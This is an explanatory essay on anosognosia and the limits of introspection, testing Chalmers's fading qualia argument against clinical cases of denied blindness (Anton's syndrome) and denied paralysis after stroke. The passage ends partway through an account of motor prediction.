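# Anosognosia, the limits of introspection and experience lost without noticing

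## The claim that a person would notice their experience fading

Anosognosia is unawareness of one's own deficit, usually after brain damage. A person who can no longer move their left arm may insist that it works, and a few people who have gone totally blind maintain that they can see, a condition neurologists call Anton's syndrome. These patients interest philosophers because one of the best-known arguments about consciousness rests on the assumption that a clear-headed person could not be badly wrong about their own present experience. Whether that assumption is safe depends a good deal on what happens to people who lose some of their sight or movement without knowing it.

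Experience here means what it is like for someone to see, hear or feel something, which philosophers also call phenomenal consciousness. The usual formula goes back to Thomas Nagel's *What is it like to be a bat?* (1974), which counts an organism as conscious when there is something it is like to be that organism. A camera and a person can both sort red objects from green ones, but a ripe tomato also looks some way to the person, and that look is part of their experience.

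Introspection is the forming of judgments about one's own current experience by attending to it. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Introspection* (2010), it must concern one's own mind, and only what is happening there now or has just happened. Someone who works out that they are angry by looking in a mirror is not introspecting. Philosophers disagree about how far to trust introspection. Some have held that people cannot be wrong about their own experience. Others hold only that people are better placed than anyone else to judge it, as a child looking into a kaleidoscope is the best person to ask about the colours inside, but may be dazzled, or colour-blind without knowing it.

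The remaining notion, the functional isomorph, needs a more careful definition, which David Chalmers (1995) gives in *Absent Qualia, Fading Qualia, Dancing Qualia*. A description of a system's functional organisation lists its components, the states each component can be in, and the rules by which those states depend on outside inputs and the previous states of all the components, and by which outputs depend on those states. It leaves out what the components are made of. Two systems are functional isomorphs if they share this organisation in enough detail to determine everything they are disposed to do, and if they are in corresponding states at the time. Without the last condition, a sleeping man might count as an isomorph of his waking twin. In principle, a brain of neurons and a device of silicon chips could be isomorphs.

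### Joe

Chalmers argues that experience depends on organisation alone, so that any functional isomorph of a conscious being has exactly the same experiences as that being. He begins by supposing the opposite, that a silicon isomorph of himself, called Robot, has no experience. He then imagines a long row of intermediate cases between himself and Robot. In the first, a chip replaces a single neuron. It takes in the same electrical and chemical signals as the neuron did, computes on them and sends out the same signals in return, so the neighbouring cells carry on as before. In the next, two chips joined by an ordinary digital link replace two neighbouring neurons. Each later case replaces more neurons, until none remain. Behaviour stays the same throughout, because every chip does the work of the neuron it replaced.

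At one end of the row, a man at a basketball game experiences the bright red and yellow uniforms, the shouting fans and a throbbing headache, while at the other end Robot cheers and complains in the same words but experiences nothing. The question is what the beings in between experience.

Experience might disappear all at once when one particular neuron is replaced by a chip. Chalmers finds this close to bizarre. A surgeon could then turn a whole field of experience on and off by swapping that one neuron and its chip back and forth. The laws of nature would contain a sharp break unlike any known elsewhere, and it would fall at an arbitrary point, such as when half or a quarter of the neurons had been replaced. He admits that nobody can disprove the idea but considers it very implausible.

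Otherwise experience fades, and somewhere along the row is a person, Joe, whose experience has dwindled without disappearing. Where the original man sees bright red, Joe sees a tepid pink. Joe hears the crowd's roar as a distant rumble and feels the headache as a mild twinge, and many shades that look different to the original man look alike to him. Yet Joe exclaims about the vivid uniforms and may well grumble about the noise. If judgments depend on how a brain functions, Joe sincerely judges that he is seeing bright red.

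In *The Conscious Mind* (1996), the book version of the argument, Chalmers considers whether Joe's words have shifted their meaning, so that "red experience" now refers to his pink experiences. He allows that this might excuse some of what Joe says, but it doesn't excuse Joe's judgments about distinctions. Joe maintains that two shirts look subtly different to him when, in his experience, they look the same, and a new meaning for "red" would not make that true.

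### Why Joe cannot notice

One might picture Joe as aware that the colours are fading but unable to say so. In 1992 the philosopher John Searle imagined a similar case, in which a patient wants to cry out that he is going blind but hears his own voice calmly reporting a red object. On this picture, the patient's beliefs are correct and only his speech is wrong.

Chalmers replies that nothing in Joe's brain could account for such beliefs. A new thought like "I can't see anything", or the amazement that would go with it, would have to change something in the brain's processes, even if Joe never expressed it. But Joe's surviving neurons do just what the same neurons do in the original man, who has no such thought, and the chips do just what the missing neurons would have done. Only a very strong dualist, who thinks beliefs can vary independently of everything that happens in the brain, could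 say that Joe is privately horrified.

Andreas Mogensen (2025) identifies the underlying assumption in *How to resist the Fading Qualia Argument*. Noticing is a cognitive process, and it depends on the organisation that the chips preserve. The original man notices no mismatch between his reports and his experience because there is none. Joe's brain goes through the same steps, so Joe notices no mismatch either, even though his is enormous. Trying harder doesn't help him, because even if he studies a shirt for ten minutes to judge how red it looks, he will carry out the same act of attention as the original man and reach the same verdict.

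Chalmers's argument depends on Joe not noticing that his experience has faded, so "Joe would notice" is a mistaken summary of it. Chalmers thinks a rational, conscious person who is so thoroughly wrong about his own experience is too implausible to accept. He concludes that experience does not fade along the row, and that Robot was conscious all along.

### The noticing premise

The argument now depends on one claim about minds, which Chalmers states as "no rational system whose cognitive mechanisms are unimpaired can be so mistaken". The claim, called the noticing premise here, is that a rational, conscious being with unimpaired cognition could not be massively wrong about its own experience. The premise allows small mistakes, such as misjudging the precise shade of a shirt, so it is much weaker than the old doctrine that people cannot be wrong about their experience at all.

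Chalmers treats the link between having an experience and being able to judge it correctly as a salient fact about conscious beings, learned from the cases we know, and not as a truth of logic. He grants that the description of Joe contains no contradiction. He compares such cases to a plate that flies upward when someone lets go of it in a vacuum on a planet's surface, which can be described coherently but would break the laws of nature. Sydney Shoemaker made a stronger claim, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy. He argued that a rational creature with the concept of pain but no introspective access to its own pains is conceptually impossible. Because Chalmers's claim rests on known cases, evidence can count against it, so neurological patients are relevant to his thought experiment about silicon.

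The evidence for this claim is mostly that, in every case we know, people who are neither distracted nor irrational can generally judge their experience accurately. But hardly anyone has been in a position to check this, because, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out, there is no accepted measure of experience that overrides what people report. Even with pain, doctors have no behavioural or physiological sign that they generally trust over the patient's word. Introspection may seem reliable partly because we are in the habit of believing each other.

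On the other hand, even pessimists about introspection find Joe's particular mistake hard to imagine. Eric Schwitzgebel (2007), in *The Unreliability of Naive Introspection*, argues that people commonly make gross errors about their current experience, even while reflecting on it calmly and carefully. But he grants that someone who looks straight at a nearby bright red object in good light, and judges that they are having an experience of red, could hardly be wrong. Joe makes exactly this mistake while looking at a bright red shirt. However, Schwitzgebel also sees no reason why a sufficiently skilled and malevolent neurosurgeon could not produce the judgment "I am having a reddish experience" directly while suppressing the experience itself. If experience does fade, Joe's surgeon has done something very similar.

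### Blindness denial and falling asleep

People who deny their own blindness seem to be counterexamples, because they believe they are having visual experiences when they probably have none. Chalmers answers that such patients are no longer fully rational. Once the mechanisms that form beliefs are damaged, he writes, "anything goes", and a person might as easily believe that he is Napoleon or that the moon is pink. Joe, by contrast, talks sensibly, draws ordinary inferences, and shows none of the confabulation (false accounts given without intent to deceive) that goes with blindness denial.

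This reply commits Chalmers to the factual claim that something is wrong with the patients' thinking in general. If a patient's only sign of bad reasoning were the false belief about sight, calling the patient irrational would make the premise true by definition but useless, because "unimpaired" would just mean "not massively wrong about experience". The reply therefore depends heavily on how the patients reason about everything else. Mogensen similarly argues that, since Anton's syndrome actually occurs, Chalmers needs to explain why unnoticed blindness in Joe should be so much harder to accept. There is also a dispute over whether Joe counts as unimpaired when his introspection is so badly wrong.

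Another objection is that experience fades every night as people fall asleep, and nobody finds this mysterious. Chalmers replies that a drowsy person also becomes slow and inattentive, and does not believe that they are wide awake and having intense experiences (unless they start dreaming, in which case the experiences may well be intense). He makes the same point about dogs, whose colour experience is presumably poorer than ours and who are also worse at telling colours apart. In these cases poorer experience comes with poorer functioning, whereas Joe's experience fades while his functioning stays the same.

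The contrast is fair, but it helps Chalmers less than it may seem to. If experience and functioning have always declined together in the cases we know, then people's ability to judge their fading experience correctly has been tested only when their functioning was changing too, and that change may be what makes the correct judgment possible. A drowsy person, for example, feels heavy, loses track of a conversation, and concludes that they are nearly asleep. Nobody has observed what a person would judge if their experience faded while their functioning stayed the same. Chalmers takes the constant pairing as a reason to think this cannot happen. A critic can accept the pairing and reply that it leaves the premise untested in the one situation where the argument needs it.

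He also has a companion argument, in which a switch flips a person's experience back and forth between two circuits. He once thought this the stronger argument, but Mogensen notes that he has since come to think it the weaker one.

### Three ways of missing something

"Not noticing" covers several different failures, and the literature on perception is full of demonstrations that get treated as one phenomenon.

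Someone reading by a window as evening comes on may not notice that the page looks much dimmer than it did an hour earlier. Noticing the change requires comparing how the page looks now with how it looked before, and errors of memory can spoil that comparison. The reader can miss the change and still be right at every moment about how the page looks at that moment.

A reader absorbed in a book may well have no opinion on whether they have been feeling the shoes on their feet until someone asks. Until then, they have made no judgment that could be wrong. Most of life is like this, since introspection, as philosophers usually understand it, is a special act of reflection that people perform now and then. Schwitzgebel compares the two ways introspection can fail to two bad secretaries, one who botches the work and one who never does it. He adds that enough caution will always turn an error into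 ignorance.

Joe, by contrast, is attending to how the shirt looks. He sincerely concludes that it looks bright red, but it doesn't. The noticing premise rules out this kind of error, in which someone misjudges their present experience while attending to it. The premise is compatible with the cases of the person at the window and the unfelt shoes. Chalmers accepts that people can miss changes at the edges of vision when their attention is elsewhere. A demonstration that people overlook something large therefore tells us little about Joe unless they are asked about it directly, look again, and are still wrong. The distinction is not always sharp. Someone who has never considered whether the whole scene in front of them is clear may still act as if it were, and it can be hard to say whether that amounts to a belief.

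### Four questions

Real people resemble Joe in some respects and differ from him in others. Four questions sort out which.

1. Is the experience really gone or faded?
2. Does the person sincerely believe that it is still there, even when someone asks and they attend to it?
3. Is their reasoning otherwise sound?
4. Are their abilities intact?

Joe's experience has faded by hypothesis, but he believes, while attending to it, that it has not. He reasons as well as the man he started out as and can still tell apart all the same wavelengths of light.

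Establishing that the experience is gone is usually the hardest part. A blind patient who describes a room might be accurately describing vivid visual images, and would then be wrong about the room and their eyes but much less wrong about their experience. The question about sincere belief excludes people who overlooked a change, never considered the matter, or are guessing or keeping up appearances. The question about reasoning includes the word "otherwise" because the false belief being examined cannot itself prove irrationality, for the reason already given.

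Real patients can be expected to fail on the question about abilities. Outsiders learn that someone has lost an experience because the person says so or can no longer do something. Without either sign, nobody has grounds to suspect a loss. Chalmers says much the same of blindsight, in which people respond better than chance to things they say they do not see. He says we postulate missing experience in them only because their behaviour shows that their processing differs from normal. A patient who answered yes to all four questions would look and sound like anyone else, so if such people exist, no clinic will ever identify one.

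At most, then, the evidence could provide a case of someone who matches Joe in everything except abilities. This might be a woman who has lost all experience in a large part of her visual field. When asked about it, she pays attention and sincerely says that she sees everything. She is sensible and reasons well, but she cannot report what is in that part of the field, however often she is tested. She would be a counterexample to the noticing premise as Chalmers words it, because she is a rational being who is massively wrong about her own experience.

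A defender could answer that her lost abilities are an impairment of her cognitive mechanisms, so the premise never applied to her. But the premise would then cover only beings with no loss of function at all, which means healthy people, whose experience has presumably not faded, and Joe. Healthy people are right when they say their experience is still there, but that gives little support to the claim that Joe would be right too.

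A patient who did not notice her visual experience fading would not show that Joe is possible. Her experience faded along with her abilities, as it does in someone falling asleep, and only her belief failed to change. It could still be true that experience never fades while functioning stays the same, and that Robot is conscious. But Chalmers would have lost his reason for finding Joe incredible, and his conclusion would need some other support. Her mistake is in one way harder to understand than Joe's, because she stays wrong despite clues such as the door frames she walks into and the faces she misses, whereas nothing in Joe's brain or behaviour could have tipped him off.

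## Anton's syndrome: total blindness denied

People with Anton's syndrome have completely lost their sight but maintain that they can see. They may be the clearest counterexamples to the noticing premise, depending on whether they lost their visual experience along with their sight, sincerely believe they still have it, and reason soundly about other things. Neurologists and philosophers disagree about all three.

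The syndrome is rare, but descriptions of it are very old. *When visual metacognition fails* (Michel, Gao and colleagues, 2024) quotes the Roman philosopher Seneca on a woman, Harpaste, who suddenly went blind and did not know it. She kept asking her attendant to move her, saying her rooms were too dark.

Usually the patient's eyes are healthy and the damage is in the brain. StatPearls' *Cortical Blindness* (2026) defines the condition as loss of vision with normal pupil reflexes, caused by damage to the striate cortex on both sides. The striate cortex, or primary visual cortex, lies in the occipital lobes at the back of the head and is the first part of the cortex to receive signals from the eyes. Each side processes half of the visual field, so damage to one side alone leaves half of a person's sight. *Anton Syndrome Following Recurrent Hemorrhagic Stroke* notes that an old injury on one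 side can combine with a new one on the other to cause total blindness. According to EyeWiki's *Anton Syndrome*, patients walk into objects and describe people or surroundings that are not there, while still denying that they are blind.

### Ursula Mercz and H.S.

In 1899 the neurologist Gabriel Anton described patients who were blind or deaf through brain damage and did not perceive it. He remarked that people with such damage vary greatly in how they judge their own losses, and that some hardly notice a severe one and keep forgetting about it. One patient, a seamstress named Ursula Mercz, had gone blind without knowing it, but she was distressed by her mild trouble finding words. Anton thought that the damage had cut her visual areas off from the rest of her brain.

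Philosophers have paid more attention to a later patient, H.S., because her doctors published parts of their conversations with her. Goldenberg, Müllbacher and Nowak (1995), in *Imagery without perception*, report that strokes in both arteries supplying the back of the brain had left her completely blind. A scan showed that only small remnants of her primary visual cortex survived, at the rear tip on the left.

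Goldenberg tested H.S. by changing what was in front of her without telling her. *A Disjunctive Theory of Introspection* (Macpherson 2010) reprints some of the conversations. H.S. said that she could see the doctor's head and, correctly, that he was wearing a white coat. He then covered his face with a black fan and kept asking about his head. She said that she saw his eyes and face. She thought he wore no glasses, though she was not sure, and she did not think he had a beard. She said he had a brown tan and a normal haircut.

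In another test he opened and shut a pair of scissors. H.S. asked whether they were scissors. When he asked if she saw them, she said that she did only vaguely and had guessed a little. He silently hid them under the table and asked what she could see of them. She described the handles at the top and the cutting part below, and confirmed that she was seeing this.

When Goldenberg held up a comb, the patient said she saw a small exercise book. She thought that there was writing on the cover but did not know what kind. When questioned further, she said it was in Latin script, in small letters without capitals. Goldenberg also asked whether the book might come from her memory, with no real book there. "I do see that there is an exercise book," she replied.

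Most patients eventually realise that they are blind. This tends to happen slowly, over days or weeks and occasionally years, and Michel and colleagues note that patients do not then return to believing they can see. In several cases, patients realised they were blind as some of their sight was returning. One would expect the reverse if people noticed blindness by finding everything gone. One explanation is that a person needs some working vision to register how much is missing.

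### Proposed causes

In modern versions of Anton's disconnection idea, damage isolates the visual areas from the areas that produce speech. The speech areas may then receive no signal that vision has failed and may fill the gap with plausible answers. Split-brain patients, whose hemispheres have been surgically separated, do something similar. When only the hemisphere without language has seen something, the speaking hemisphere often makes up an explanation for what the person did in response. Abutalebi, Arcari and colleagues (2007), in *Anton's Syndrome following Callosal Disconnection*, describe a patient whose stroke affected the left occipital lobe but not the right, along with the corpus callosum, the bundle of fibres that joins the hemispheres. They suggest that disconnecting the occipital lobes can be enough to cause the syndrome. Zukić and colleagues (2014), in *Anton's Syndrome due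 to Bilateral Ischemic Occipital Lobe Strokes*, also favour disconnection, which they attribute to injured white matter in the parietal lobes.

This is a plausible account of the confabulation, but Michel and colleagues object that it does not explain the rest of the patients' behaviour. A patient who knew she was blind but could not say so could still show it without words, for instance by feeling her way along the wall.

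Another old proposal is that patients deny their blindness because they cannot bear it. Ursula Mercz's case counts against this, since she was distressed by a small difficulty with words but untroubled by the loss of her sight. One could reply that people deny only losses too painful to admit, and that her speech problem was too mild to be one of them. But the theory also has to explain why Anton's syndrome nearly always follows brain damage, even though people who lose their eyes have just as much to deny. People who have lost only part of their sight also usually accept the loss once a test proves it. And H.S. volunteered that she saw very little, "only contours", which Goldenberg thought she was unlikely to say if she was trying to hide her blindness.

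Memory loss might contribute to the denial if patients forget what normal sight was like, or forget each failure to see something before noticing a pattern. *Recurrent Bilateral Occipital Infarct with Cortical Blindness and Anton Syndrome* (Yew et al., 2014) lists memory loss or confusion among the possible causes, which fits Anton's remark about forgetting. However, most patients learn over time that they are blind and retain the knowledge, which would be unlikely if a lasting memory deficit caused the denial.

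Goldenberg and colleagues proposed that H.S. mistook mental images for sight. They could often trace what she claimed to see to something she had heard or touched, as with the scissors. In 1907, Redlich and Bonvicini had similarly suggested that a patient who hears someone strike a match, or feels its warmth, mistakes a remembered image of a match for the real thing. H.S. could apparently form mental images, because she correctly answered questions about the shapes of letters and the shapes and colours of objects. This evidence is indirect, since a person might know that a lemon is yellow without picturing one, but questions about the shapes of letters are harder to answer without picturing them.

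The most recent work looks for what the patients' brain lesions have in common. In *Network Localization of Awareness in Visual and Motor Anosognosia*, Kletenik, Gaudet and colleagues (2023) analysed 267 lesion locations from people with loss of vision or with weakness, only some of whom were aware of their deficit. They used scans of 1,000 healthy people to find which other regions are normally active at the same times as each location. Lesions that left people unaware of visual loss tended to be connected to the visual association cortex, which processes signals after the primary visual cortex, and to the posterior cingulate, on the inner surface of the brain. The hippocampus, which is essential to memory, also appeared in the results.

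Monai, Pini and colleagues (2023), in *Convergence of Visual and Motor Awareness in Human Parietal Cortex*, found that Anton's syndrome depends on damage to the visual cortex on both sides, both in and beyond the striate area, together with disconnection of frontal and parietal regions that control attention. Barojas-Alvarez, Longoria-Ibarrola and colleagues (2021), in *Anton syndrome after subarachnoid hemorrhage and delayed cerebral ischemia*, had argued from a single patient that damage to both occipital lobes is not sufficient. They suggested that the syndrome may also need damage to the right frontal and parietal lobes, which disturbs metacognition, the monitoring of one's own mental states.

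These studies make it likely that denial requires some fault besides the one that causes the blindness. But the two network studies used connections from healthy brains, so their results are estimates of what each lesion disrupted. None of the studies establishes what a patient experiences. A fault in monitoring might explain why a patient mistakes mental images for sight, or why a patient with no visual experience does not realise it.

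### What the patients experience

Patricia Churchland brought the syndrome into recent philosophy of mind in 1988, as one of several cases meant to unsettle ordinary assumptions about consciousness. She argued that if people can be blind without knowing it, they have no infallible access even to something as simple as whether they are experiencing colours and shapes. Alvin Goldman replied that nobody had shown that ordinary people believe in infallible access. He suggested that they may believe only that people normally know their own states of mind, which a rare disorder would not disprove. His reply resembles Chalmers's claim that such patients are no longer fully rational, and both philosophers accept that the patients are wrong about their experience.

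Churchland argued that they were wrong because the damage that causes the blindness also destroys the areas that produce visual images, leaving the patients with nothing visual to report. That is too sweeping, given how H.S. answered questions about letters and colours. Ophthalmology Times' *Cortically blind patient preserved visual imagery* describes another case, which may support the idea that imagery does not depend on the primary visual cortex. Goldenberg and colleagues were more cautious and allowed that imagery may require some islands of visual cortex to survive.

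Macpherson reaches the same conclusion as Churchland by a different argument. In the usual two-part theory of delusions, a strange experience prompts a strange belief, and a fault in reasoning then stops the person from giving the belief up. A man with the Capgras delusion, for instance, may find that his wife no longer feels familiar, conclude that an impostor has replaced her, and keep believing it whatever anyone says. Applied to H.S., the theory implies that she had a visual experience like that of seeing a book and believed she was seeing one. Macpherson doubts that H.S. had any visual experience.

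One of her reasons comes from Charles Bonnet syndrome, in which people with impaired sight have complex visual hallucinations of people, animals, plants or whole scenes. In a study she quotes, 49 patients (82 per cent) said that they always knew immediately that what they saw was unreal. So a visual experience without sight does not by itself make a person believe that they are seeing. The difference also cannot be that Anton's patients have more convincing experiences, because they often describe theirs as vague and blurry, while a Charles Bonnet hallucination can be clearer than reality. Neither group can control what appears.

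The comparison shows that an experience alone would not explain H.S.'s belief, but she may still have had one along with some other impairment. Michel and colleagues suggest that some Anton's patients, unlike Charles Bonnet patients, have lost the ability to tell signals generated by their own brains from signals that come from outside. People with Charles Bonnet syndrome who retain some sight can also compare a hallucinated cat with the armchair it appears to be sitting on, whereas H.S. had no real sight to compare anything with.

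Macpherson's other reasons come from the way H.S. talked. She claimed to see the doctor's eyes but was unsure whether there were glasses in front of them. Her reports followed what she heard and what the doctor's questions implied. If each report described an actual visual experience, then in her experience lettering must have appeared on a book cover when the doctor asked about it, and scissors must have appeared when she heard snipping. Macpherson thinks that a normal person whose visual experience changed like this would be disturbed and would mention it. It is simpler to suppose that H.S. had no visual experience and unintentionally made up answers that fitted what she already believed.

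Sean Allen-Hermanson, in *Introspection, Anton's Syndrome, and Human Echolocation*, is unconvinced by Macpherson's objection. He says that mental images are often unstable, indistinct and hard to describe, and that they come and go unbidden. H.S. believed her sight was very poor, so she could easily have assumed she had missed the doctor taking the scissors out of his pocket. Allen-Hermanson also points out that the objection applies to Macpherson's own theory, because H.S. should have found any shifts in her reports odd whether or not she was having visual experiences. Whatever kept her from noticing them, perhaps the short-term memory loss that often accompanies the syndrome, could also have kept her from noticing shifts in her images.

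The conversations fit both theories. A woman with no visual experience who was guessing what a doctor looks like would probably choose a normal haircut and no beard, and so would a woman picturing a typical doctor. Mental images also leave a lot undecided. Someone who pictures a friend's face may be unable to say whether the friend in the picture is wearing glasses. The lettering on the exercise book is a similar case, since an imagined book may gain small letters or capitals only when someone asks which it has. After the doctor silently hid the scissors, H.S. had no reason to stop believing they were there or to stop picturing them.

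Other evidence about H.S. suggests that she was mistaking mental images for sight. She could apparently form images, and she insisted that her sensation was visual. She admitted that it was not like normal sight, calling it vague, blurred and "somehow farther away", which is a fair description of a mental image. If she was having mental images, she was right that her experience was visual and roughly right about its quality. She was wrong about its source, like someone who dreams of a tiger and believes that there is a tiger in the room.

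Other patients show no sign of mistaking an image for sight. Michel and colleagues cite a man who could not say how many fingers his doctor was holding up, and who described none. When the doctor reminded him that he had claimed to see well, he raised his voice and answered, "I can see well!!!" Many patients, like him, simply deny that anything is wrong. Michel and colleagues add that if images explained every case, patients who recovered should report that the images had stopped, or that they now recognised them as imaginary, but the case reports do not specifically mention this.

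For patients who deny everything, Allen-Hermanson suggests another explanation, that they may not fully believe what they are saying. When challenged, patients will often admit a particular mistake and blame the lighting or their glasses, but they will not readily admit to being blind. He takes these admissions as a sign that they have some awareness of their blindness. Ned Block (1996), in *How Not To Find the Neural Correlate of Consciousness*, likewise remarks that one can often elicit implicit knowledge of blindness from these patients.

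This defends the patients' introspection only if the awareness makes their denials insincere. Blaming the light does not show insincerity, because a sighted person who failed to recognise something in a dim room would do the same. Implicit knowledge can also exist alongside a sincere false belief. A patient might feel for the door frame while sincerely saying that she sees it. The noticing premise concerns what people judge when they attend to their experience, and her judgment would still be wrong.

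### Judgments and pseudo-judgments

Macpherson thinks that Anton's patients have no visual experience, but she denies that they misjudge their experience. Her reason involves an argument about zombies that she reconstructs from Sydney Shoemaker. In philosophy, a zombie is a creature that functions just as a normal human being does but has no experience. It would have "ersatz" pains, which are caused by injury and lead to tears and the judgment "I am in pain", just as real pains do, but do not hurt.

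1. If zombies are possible, ersatz states are possible.
2. If ersatz states are possible, people do not know whether they have experiences, since an ersatz state could have produced the very same judgment.
3. People do know that they have experiences.
4. So ersatz states are impossible, and zombies are too.

Macpherson finds the premises plausible but doubts the conclusion. Zombies seem conceivable, and Anton's patients, as she understands them, already make the kind of error that causes the difficulty in the second step.

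Macpherson's solution borrows from disjunctivism. Disjunctivists hold that seeing a table and hallucinating one are different kinds of mental state, even if the person cannot tell them apart. Macpherson does not accept this about perception, but she applies the same pattern to introspection. When someone introspects and correctly judges that they are having a visual experience, the experience is part of the judgment, so the judgment cannot exist without it. Someone who has no visual experience can at most make what Macpherson calls a pseudo-judgment. They cannot tell it from a real judgment by reflection alone, and it leads them to say the same words. On this account, H.S. pseudo-judged, rather than falsely judged, that she was having a visual experience.

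Macpherson answers the worry that nobody could then know whether they were judging or only pseudo-judging. She argues that being unable to tell two conditions apart can work in one direction only. A very drunk man may be unable to tell that he is drunk, but a sober man can often tell that he is sober, and the same is true of dreaming and being awake. Similarly, someone who has an experience can know that she has it, even though someone without it could not know that she lacked it.

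Whether zombies are possible then depends on what "functions just as a human being does" includes. If a zombie needs only an inner state that leads it to say "I'm in pain", a pseudo-judgment is enough, and such "limited" zombies are possible. If it needs to make genuine introspective judgments, it would have to be an "unlimited" zombie, which is impossible because experience is part of such judgments and zombies have none. Macpherson thinks that people who find unlimited zombies conceivable are really conceiving of limited ones.

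The theory rules out one kind of mistake about experience, but it has little effect on the noticing premise. H.S. asserted that she was seeing, defended the claim under questioning and relied on it to answer further questions. Macpherson suspects that she could call pseudo-judgments a second, very different kind of judgment without losing anything essential to her view. If so, one can still ask whether a rational person could make this second kind of judgment about most of their experience, and the theory gives no reason to think that they could not.

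It also allows for the opposite mistake, in which someone has an experience but judges that they do not. Block describes a patient of Hartmann and colleagues who regarded himself as blind and could do no better than chance at telling whether a room was lit. Yet he could read single words and recognise faces in the upper right of his visual field, because an island of his primary visual cortex had survived. Asked how he knew, he said "it clicks", and he denied seeing anything. Block thinks the patient may have been using visual information without any visual experience. If so, he was right that he had no visual experience and wrong only about being blind.

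### The four questions

These patients have certainly lost their sight. It is disputed whether they have also lost visual experience, and the answer probably varies from patient to patient. H.S. seems to have had images, while the man who could not count fingers may have had no visual experience at all.

H.S. also seems to have been sincere. Goldenberg asked her directly whether she was seeing and suggested that she might be remembering instead, but she gave the same answer. Allen-Hermanson's doubts about sincerity are harder to dismiss for patients who deny any problem, though there is little evidence for them. Macpherson would add that, strictly speaking, patients without visual experience are not judging that they have it.

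Chalmers's reply works only if all the patients also reason badly about other things, and some do. Blindness from damage to the visual pathway before it reaches the cortex, such as a tumour pressing on the optic tract, tends to produce the syndrome only when the prefrontal cortex is damaged too, which can impair thinking in general. Memory loss and confusion are common. Barojas-Alvarez and colleagues associate right-hemisphere damage with the Cotard delusion, in which people believe that they are dead, and this is the sort of thing Chalmers means by "anything goes".

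The evidence does not show that all patients with Anton's syndrome reason poorly in general. Michel and colleagues cite a 2009 report by Davis and colleagues on a patient whose cognition was preserved despite several strokes, though the report's title calls the case atypical. Ursula Mercz judged her own speech correctly. H.S. drew reasonable conclusions from the sound of scissors and from what doctors usually wear, and she sometimes admitted when she had guessed. She would not give up the belief that she could see, but if that is the only fault in a patient's reasoning, it cannot count as independent evidence of irrationality.

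Chalmers could instead point to the lesion studies, which suggest that something besides vision has gone wrong. However, a fault in monitoring one's own sight is much narrower than irrationality, and a person might have it while reasoning perfectly well about everything else. The clearest counterexample to the noticing premise would be a totally blind patient with no visual images, no implicit awareness of being blind, and normal results on tests of memory and reasoning. Allen-Hermanson, drawing on a 2003 review by Forde and Wallesch, says it remains to be seen whether anyone can confidently rule out both the images and the implicit awareness in any patient.

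## Paralysis denied after a stroke

H.S. could not see the scissors to check what she said about them, but someone with a paralysed arm can usually look at it. Even so, some people whose stroke has paralysed one side of the body (hemiplegia) insist that the arm works, and many of them say it has just moved when it has been lying still. Neurologists call this condition anosognosia for hemiplegia.

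C.C., an 80-year-old woman with a paralysed left side, told the neuropsychologist Anna Berti and her colleagues that she could move her left arm. The examiner held up a finger and asked C.C. to touch it with her left hand. She did not move, but when the examiner asked whether she had touched the finger, she said yes. Later the examiner asked her to clap. She replied that she was not at the theatre, then lifted her right hand to the middle of her body and moved it as if striking the left one. When the examiner pointed out that there had been no sound, C.C. said, "I never make any noise." The philosopher Tim Bayne reprints the interview in *Anosognosia, Schizophrenia, and Multiplicity*.

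The French neurologist Joseph Babinski coined the word anosognosia in 1914 for two patients like C.C., who he said "were unaware of or seemed to be unaware" of their paralysis, according to *Anosognosia for motor deficits in patients with left hemisphere lesions* (2025). Both had damage to the right hemisphere, and Babinski wondered whether only right-sided damage caused the condition. It does seem to be more common after right-sided damage, but strokes on the left often take away language, which makes patients hard to interview. *Theoretical, Clinical, and Rehabilitative Aspects of Anosognosia an Extended Editorial* (2026) cites results by Cocchini and colleagues suggesting that doctors have missed cases after left-sided damage.

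How common it is depends on how soon after the stroke doctors check for it. Vocat, Staub and colleagues (2010), in *Anosognosia for hemiplegia*, followed 58 people in Switzerland who had a right-hemisphere stroke and a weak or paralysed left arm. Within three days of the stroke, 32 per cent were unaware of the weakness or paralysis. The figure fell to 18 per cent after a week and 5 per cent after six months. *The neurological implications of metacognition* (2026) gives a range of 10 to 18 per cent for people with one-sided weakness soon after a stroke.

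### Knowing without admitting

Many patients who deny their paralysis behave as if they knew about it. Some are content to stay in bed. Antoniello and Gottesman (2019), in *The Phenomenology of Acute Anosognosia for Hemiplegia*, asked 29 patients in New York to grab the examiner's hand with their left hand. Seven used their right hand to pull the examiner's hand to the left one or to lift the limp left hand to the examiner's, while saying that their left arm was not weak.

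Marcel, Tegnér and Nimmo-Smith (2004), in *Anosognosia for plegia*, tested 64 stroke patients with one-sided paralysis. They asked the patients how well they could now clap, tie a knot or row a boat, compared with their usual ability, and how well the examiner would manage in the patient's present state. Elder (2013) reports in *Proprioception, Anosognosia, and the Richness of Conscious Experience* that many patients who overrated themselves gave a more accurate answer about the examiner, and that nobody made the opposite mistake. Patients who took their present state to be normal should have said that the examiner could row as well as ever, so something about the paralysis must have registered with those who didn't. When asked how they would do these tasks themselves, some patients gave answers such as "I use a machine".

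Fotopoulou, Pernigo and colleagues (2010), in *Implicit awareness in anosognosia for hemiplegia*, looked for this hidden knowledge in reaction times. Fourteen patients with left-sided paralysis completed short sentences while holding back the obvious last word. Some sentences concerned paralysis and disability, some were unpleasant in other ways, and some were neutral. Compared with patients who knew they were paralysed, those who denied it were especially slow with the sentences about disability. When they then rated how far the same sentences applied to them, they denied that those about disability described them. Doctors had presumably questioned both groups about paralysis, so familiarity with the topic is unlikely to explain the difference.

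The deniers also had damage in different places, including the front of the insula, a region folded deep inside each hemisphere. Fotopoulou proposes that signals about the failed movement reach the brain, but that this damage stops them from becoming part of what patients explicitly know about themselves.

The strangest evidence comes from a patient of the neurologist V. S. Ramachandran, whom Elder describes. Cold water in the left ear stimulates the balance system and sometimes lifts the denial for a while. After Ramachandran tried it, the woman said that her arm had been paralysed "continuously for several days now". A few hours later she was denying it again, and she claimed to have said that her arms were fine. (The water's effect also counts against the idea that patients deny paralysis because they cannot face it.)

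Elder thinks patients may get this knowledge from a change, at the edge of their attention, in how their body feels. Some of them make excuses before they have tried and failed to do anything, as C.C. did with her remark about the theatre, which suggests they did not learn of the problem from the failure. However, Elder grants that none of the cases shows whether the knowledge is conscious. A patient could also have got it from earlier failures, or from signals that never affected experience.

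### The motor-prediction account

The leading explanation of why patients say that the arm has moved begins with how movement normally works.

1. Someone decides to raise an arm, and the brain sends a command to the muscles.
2. The brain keeps a copy of the command and uses it to predict how the movement will feel.
3. A comparison process checks the prediction against the signals that come back from the arm.
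4. If the two match, the person is aware mainly of the predicted movement. If they do not, the person notices that something has gone wrong.

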